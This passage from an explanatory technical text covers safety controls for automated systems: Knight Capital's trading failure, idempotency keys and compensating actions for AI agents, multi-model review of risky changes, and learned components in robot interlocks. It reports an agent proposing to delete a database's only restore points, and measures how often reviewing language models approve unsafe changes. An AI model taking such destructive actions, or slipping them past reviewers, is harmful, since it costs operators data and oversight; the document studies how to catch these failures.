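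A rule against such failures was already in force. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have controls designed to prevent the entry of orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear erroneous. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the limits to the total for each customer and for the broker, so many small orders count together. Knight's monitoring screen didn't meet this standard because it showed trades only after they had happened. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

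Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Gaps in such controls still occur. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms exclude certain types of order from their checks, set unreasonable limits or rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them. Knight's price check had a similar gap, since it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders.

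### Retries and idempotency keys

When a reply gets lost, an agent can't tell whether its command worked, and repeating the command may repeat the effect. In the tank, repeating "fill to 700 L" does no harm, but repeating "add 20 L" adds another 20 L. Similarly, an agent can safely repeat "delete readings from before 7 October 2024", but repeating "delete the oldest 86,400 readings" deletes another day's readings.

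*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, calls an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, which makes it safe to retry. An ordinary payment isn't idempotent. If one reply in 1,000 gets lost and an agent makes 1,000 payments a day, automatic retries will cause about one double payment a day.

An idempotency key prevents this. The client attaches a unique value to each request and uses the same value when it retries. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes what the server does with a repeated key:

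- If the payment succeeded and only the reply was lost, the server returns the saved result.
- If the payment failed midway and the database undid the partial work, the server can safely start again from the beginning.
- If some of the work remains, the server recovers its state and continues from there.

If the first request is still running, the server can tell the client to retry later. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with different contents, such as a new amount.

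When an AI agent sends requests, the software around the model should create each idempotency key. A language model that gets no reply may write a payment request again with a new key, and the server would treat it as a second payment. The software can avoid this by deriving the key from the task, for example from the invoice number. Servers usually delete keys after a while, so the software also has to stop retrying before then.

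### Compensating actions

A transaction can undo only the changes in its own database. Suppose the plant has to move its old readings to an archive that another company runs. No ordinary transaction covers both systems, so the job may stop after copying the readings but before deleting the originals. Designers can give each step a compensating action that offsets it. Deleting the copy offsets the first step, and restoring the deleted rows offsets the second. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

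The order of the steps also matters. If the software copies the readings and checks the copy before deleting the originals, a crash partway through leaves duplicates, whereas the same crash could lose the data if the software deleted the originals first.

Compensation offsets an action's effects but doesn't erase them. Knight could sell its unwanted shares only at a loss. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors who traded at those prices also gained or lost money. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail or publishing a password, can't be compensated for at all, so preventing harm depends entirely on the checks made beforehand.

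A compensating action can fail or run twice, so it needs its own idempotency key. The agent's memory must also match the restored data. If the software restores the deleted readings but keeps the agent's history, the agent may treat the deletion as done and never repeat it. Neon, a database company, recommends saving the agent's state with each database snapshot.

Designers can also delay deletion. The gate could mark old readings as deleted, which would hide them from ordinary use at once, and a separate job could remove them after 30 days. Until then, a person could restore them with one command. This gives people a month rather than milliseconds to correct a mistake, provided the agent can't run the final removal itself.

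### Several models certify a change

Some harmful commands break no fixed rule. In an example from He and Yu, an agent that has to free disk space finds a backup directory named "active", misunderstands the name and proposes to delete the contents. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but the directory holds the database's only active restore points.

Their June 2026 proposal is to have several language models review such changes. The agent submits the change with supporting evidence. The system selects reviewers from different model families and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each reviewer has read-only access to the relevant data and returns a signed vote.

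The number of reviewers depends on a risk score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R_base) × (1 − ηU)

R_base is the largest of three quantities that measure the reach and privilege of the change, how irreversible it is, and how sensitive the data are. U measures how incomplete or outdated the evidence is, and η sets the weight given to U. If R_base is 0.8, U is 0.5 and η is 0.4, then R = 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. In the tests, changes with low, medium and high scores got two, four and seven reviewers, respectively.

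Each approval counts in proportion to the reviewer's weight and past reliability, and the total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk. Reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. The gate then checks the signatures and voids the approval if the relevant system state has changed since the vote. This leaves less time for the state to change unnoticed between the check and the action.

He and Yu tested the system on 370 invented cloud and database changes, 120 of them unsafe, and ran each five times:

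| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Different models in different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3 percent corresponds to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. But the trials were 120 scenarios run five times each, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. Even a perfect record on 120 independent scenarios would show only that the error rate was below about 2.5 percent. He and Yu also develop the framework that the system belongs to and wrote the criteria for what counts as unsafe.

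The main risk is that the reviewers make the same errors, much as one cause can disable both of the tank's trip channels. If two models each approve 18.5 percent of unsafe changes, they will both approve the same 3.4 percent if their errors are independent, and the same 18.5 percent if their errors always coincide.

In simulations by He and Yu, the full system approved 0.1 percent of unsafe changes when errors were independent, 0.8 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4 percent when errors were fully correlated. The true correlation for a new kind of change is hard to know in advance, and it can shift whenever a provider updates a model.

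Shared errors only partly explain why several copies of one model did poorly. The copies were also all of a small, fast model, while the full system included larger ones. Replacing the specialised roles with generic ones also raised unsafe approvals from 0.3 to 14.8 percent.

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same information. If the monitoring system lists a backup that doesn't exist, a security auditor and a backup specialist may both approve deleting the real one. A restore test, like the one in the nightly deletion, would reveal the missing backup, but a third reviewer with the same data probably would not.

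The median review took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. That is fast enough to check changes to access rights or deletions of old records, but far too slow to check each order in a system like Knight's, which made about 1,500 trades a second. In the design by He and Yu, fixed rules apply first, and the reviewers handle questions that depend on context.

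## Whether the interlock itself may contain learned parts

In He and Yu's approval system, language models help decide whether a change to a database goes ahead. A neural network could also be part of a physical interlock, where it can recognise some hazards that simple sensors miss, but engineers disagree about whether a safety function may depend on one.

Suppose a robot arm moves heavy parts, and people walk into its area 20 times a day. A laser scanner at ankle height stops the arm when anything comes within 2 m. The scanner only measures distance, so it also stops the arm for a passing pallet. A camera above the area feeds a neural network that checks for people ten times a second. The camera system can miss a person, signal a stop when nobody is there, or break.

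### The case for keeping AI out

Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* concludes that AI should be used only in functions that are not safety-related. Omron sells conventional safety equipment, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the paper's two arguments can be judged on their merits.

The first problem is that nobody can reliably tell a healthy AI system from a faulty one. Engineers often run two copies of a safety channel and treat different outputs for the same input as a sign of a fault. Omron argues that this test doesn't work for AI, because a healthy system may give different outputs for the same input, and a fault may lie in one of a network's hidden layers.

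This is true of a language model that chooses its words partly at random. It is much less true of a camera network, whose weights are fixed after training. On suitable hardware, the same picture always gives the same result, which is why the satellite chip described earlier can check itself by calculating everything twice. This comparison detects a broken chip, but it won't show that the network missed a person, because two working copies will miss the same person.

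Omron's second argument is stronger. Functional safety calculations assume that the chance of failure stays constant during a device's normal working life, but a network's error rate depends on how closely its inputs resemble its training data. A network trained on summer pictures may miss more people when they wear dark winter coats, even though nothing has broken. Omron therefore regards a good test result as only a sample from one point in time.

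Taking more pictures helps less than it seems to. Someone crouching behind a crate looks much the same in ten pictures in a row, so a network that misses a person in 5 percent of single pictures may miss a person in all ten close to 5 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, that would happen only about once in 10 trillion tries.

Conventional software has no constant failure rate either, as the Therac-25 showed. Safety standards therefore require developers to specify what the software must do and to check each stage of the work against that specification. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that AI developers use very different methods from those the standards recommend, so they have to fill the gap with other safety arguments. For the camera, nobody can write a complete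 specification of what a person looks like.

If the network has no safety role, protection is not reduced when the network misses a person or a camera breaks. However, the scanner still stops the arm for every pallet, and it may miss someone who leans in over a table, above its beam.

### Learned detection with conventional hardware around it

A second position is that the network may request a stop, while conventional safety hardware checks that the camera and network are working and stops the arm. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, launched a platform in June 2026 that could support such a design. It argues that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots work outside cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key".

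The platform, called Halos for Robotics, includes a safety processor that is physically isolated from the main computer and has its own power, clocks and connections. One of its reference designs combines fixed cameras around a worksite with AI perception and safety logic. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

A failed camera is the easiest case for this kind of design. If the picture freezes while the area is empty, the network keeps reporting "nobody here" ten times a second, and a watchdog detects no fault. The safety hardware can detect the frozen picture and stop the arm if it controls the blinking pattern of a lamp in the camera's view. NVIDIA lists camera tests, watermarking and a safety protocol for the sensor link among the platform's functions.

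A missed person is much harder to detect. The platform's chip has more than 22,000 safety mechanisms, but they check only for faults in the chip. If a healthy chip runs the network correctly on a clear picture, and the network fails to recognise someone behind a large box, none of them reports a fault. The number of mechanisms therefore doesn't measure how often the network misses people.

Only trials with people can measure how often the network misses a person entering. By the 3/n rule for fault injection, showing with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one entry in 10,000 takes about 30,000 varied entries without a miss. At 20 entries a day and 250 working days a year, that is six years of entries for this robot, and retraining the network would restart the count.

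The conventional hardware can't recognise a false stop either. It carries out the network's request whether or not anyone is there.

### Limits that need no recognition

A third position bases the safety case on measurable limits outside the AI. Developers often call restrictions around an AI model "guardrails", and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York describes them as a growing trend in discussions of AI risk.

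For the robot, one such limit is on the arm's speed, which sensors in the joints can measure. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing a moving mass of 10 kg from 2 m/s to 0.25 m/s cuts its energy from 20 joules to about 0.3. If the camera misses a person, the arm then bumps them lightly instead of hitting them hard. A slow arm can still crush a hand against a table, so the design also needs a limit on force.

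These limits hold even if the network is wrong or the camera has failed. If they always apply, each movement takes eight times as long. The scanner can reduce this delay by imposing the low speed only when something is near.

The approach works best when a simple sensor can measure the hazard, such as speed, force, distance or the level in a tank. It is harder to apply when the hazard depends on what an object is. The robot can treat everything within 2 m as a person, but a car can't brake hard for every plastic bag on a motorway. A car's independent limits would have to depend on a judgement about what is in the road, which usually comes from a learned system.

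The three positions give different results for the camera:

| Position | Missed person | False stop | Failed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in safety functions | The scanner still protects | None from the camera, but the scanner stops for pallets | Protection unchanged |
| AI calls for stops, safety hardware monitors it | No alarm, unless another sensor detects the person | The arm stops | The hardware detects most failures and stops the arm |
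| Limits outside the AI | The limits reduce the harm | The camera may stop the arm, but safety doesn't depend on it | The limits still hold |

### Adding stops and withholding them

A learned part may be able to add a stop that the conventional protection would not have made, or to prevent one that the conventional protection would have made. Much of the disagreement disappears when designers consider these two abilities separately.

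An engineer can let the camera stop the arm without letting it override the scanner by wiring their contacts in series, so that the arm moves only while both report a clear area. If the network is stuck on "clear", the scanner protects people just as it would without a camera. If the arm instead stops only when both devices detect something, the camera can override the scanner's stop for a pallet, but also for a person it mistakes for a pallet.

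Let s be the chance that the scanner misses an entry and c the chance that the camera does. If either device can stop the arm, a person gets through only when both miss, so the combined chance is at most the smaller of s and c. If both have to agree, one miss is enough, and the chance is at least the larger of the two. Suppose the scanner misses one entry in 10,000 and the camera one in 20. With 5,000 entries a year:

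| The arm stops if | Missed entries |
|---|---|
| the scanner detects something | one in 2 years |
| either device detects something | one in 40 years if the misses are independent, and at worst one in 2 years |
| both devices detect something | about 250 a year |

The same camera therefore improves the protection in the first arrangement and makes it 500 times worse in the second. The first arrangement doesn't require proof that c is 5 percent, because its protection can't be worse than that of the scanner alone.

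*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect some benefit from such an addition. The researchers, who include staff of a sensor maker and a certification company, write that traditional requirements do not permit AI algorithms in safety circuits, but that AI could reduce dangerous errors by making the channels more diverse, as two kinds of level sensor do for the tank. In the robot's area, the camera can detect the person leaning over the table, and the scanner can detect the person in dark clothes.

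However, AI is commercially attractive mostly because it can withhold stops. A camera that can only add stops can't make the arm more productive than the scanner alone, except by preventing accidents. NVIDIA advertises its camera design as a way to maximise throughput as well as safety. Recognising people usually raises throughput only if the robot keeps moving, or moves faster, where a simpler sensor would have stopped or slowed it. A buyer should ask which stops the system withholds and what evidence shows that withholding each one is safe.

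The power to withhold is not always obvious. A network has it if it can shrink the scanner's protected zone, switch the arm to a faster mode, reset a trip or hide an alarm. Designers can find such cases by assuming that the network gives the most dangerous possible output at every moment, and then checking whether the remaining protection is still adequate. (A language-model judge that can object to commands but not approve them passes this test.)

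The test also permits some of the productivity gain. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the scanner and arm together need 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 m. Adding 0.85 m for the person's reach gives 1.65 m, so a stop triggered at 2 m is early enough even when the arm is at full speed. Between 2 and 4 m, the network can slow the arm for a person or keep it at full speed for a pallet. If it mistakes a person for a pallet, the scanner still stops the arm in time.

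For the tank, a learned anomaly detector could have its own contact in the pump's trip circuit, as long as it can't hold the contactor closed or change the 850 L limit.

### How an extra stop can still do harm

Even a camera that can only add stops may weaken the protection over time. If it always stops the arm when someone is 3 m away, nobody reaches the scanner's zone, and a failed scanner can go unnoticed for years. Technicians should therefore test the scanner with the camera's stop disabled. People may also come to rely on the camera. Workers used to the arm stopping early may walk towards it without looking, and a manager may decide the scanner no longer needs replacing.

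False stops are the more immediate problem. The network processes 288,000 pictures in an eight-hour day. If it wrongly detects a person in one picture in 100,000, it stops the arm needlessly about three times a day. With 20 real entries a day, roughly one stop in eight is false. In an area that people enter only once a week, the same network would produce about 14 false stops for each real one, and staff would soon expect every stop to be false.

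CISA and its partners ask operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real events. They warn that alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further human error. Requiring a detection in two consecutive pictures would prevent some false alarms, but it would delay every real stop by a tenth of a second, in which a walking person covers 16 cm. It would also do little about a coat on a hook, which looks like a person in both pictures.

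Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports on this trade-off in a simulated robot arm. The German research institute, working for Hitachi, trained a controller to move a workpiece while a person entered the area in different ways. It then added protective measures around the controller and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them worked better than using any one alone. The measures also intervened in some scenarios that the controller would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable, but its account doesn't give the rates, so readers can't judge that for themselves.

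If a machine isn't safe when it stops, a false stop can injure someone. Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms. On a car or a walking robot, a part that can only add stops therefore needs the same scrutiny as one that can withhold them.

### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, offers a way to classify these cases. It observes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. Its example scheme has six usage levels. The last column applies them to the robot:

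| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and automatic decisions are possible | The network decides whether the arm must stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | The network tells technicians that the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A learned tool generates the stop logic |
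| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A learned tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The network slows the arm before anyone reaches the scanner's zone |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

Level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The camera that can only add stops seems to fit if the scanner alone reduces the risk enough. If the safety calculation also relies on the camera, the camera is part of the safety function and belongs in A1, even though the wiring is the same.

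The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional requirements and methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the technical report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them may be in Class I.

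Level and class together determine what a developer has to do. At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for any class, because separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. At all other levels, including C, Class III has no adequate set of requirements. The makers of a stop-only camera therefore still have to show that its network belongs in Class II, for example through extra testing and a design that limits the network's effect. The scheme also allows learning during operation only at level D, so the camera's network must not change after installation.

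These classes help engineers ask the right questions, but answering them takes judgement. Two assessors could well disagree about whether a particular detector belongs in Class II or Class III. The report presents the table as an example.

### The standard that is meant to follow

A more demanding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation in three parts. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function around an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Developers are supposed to use it with existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects.

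Part 3 gives application examples. Serbia's standards institute lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a supplier who claims a product "meets TS 22440" should say which part and which draft.

NVIDIA says it holds the convenorship, the leading role in a working group, for both TS 22440 and IEC 61508. Standards groups need people who understand the technology, and many of these people work for companies that sell it. But a buyer should not treat a company's position in the group as evidence that its products are safe.

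### Official guidance and European law

The best-known sentence in the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners warns against using "AI such as LLMs" (large language models) to make safety decisions, but the guidance as a whole is less absolute. It also mentions small predictive models that run on modern industrial controllers and help detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. It expects some operators to move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as their processes mature.

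The agencies still want conventional protection behind such models. In voluntary guidance, they ask operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, to include AI failures in their safety procedures, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also acknowledge that problems can escalate before a person notices them, so a human in the loop can't replace the robot's scanner.

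Klüver and colleagues point out that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which becomes binding on manufacturers in January 2027, counts "software that performs a safety function" as a safety component. A program that determines when a robot arm must stop can therefore fall under the regulation in its own right, not just as part of the robot.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. This clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network that stopped learning before delivery, so a manufacturer should settle this with an assessor before designing the safety function around such a network.

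The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Neither article specifies whether a neural network may serve as the interlock. For the robot, a hard-wired emergency stop would be the natural way to provide the button.

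The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Because machinery has its own regulation, the maker of the robot's camera has to check in the amended texts whether the AI law or the machinery regulation sets its duties, and when they begin.
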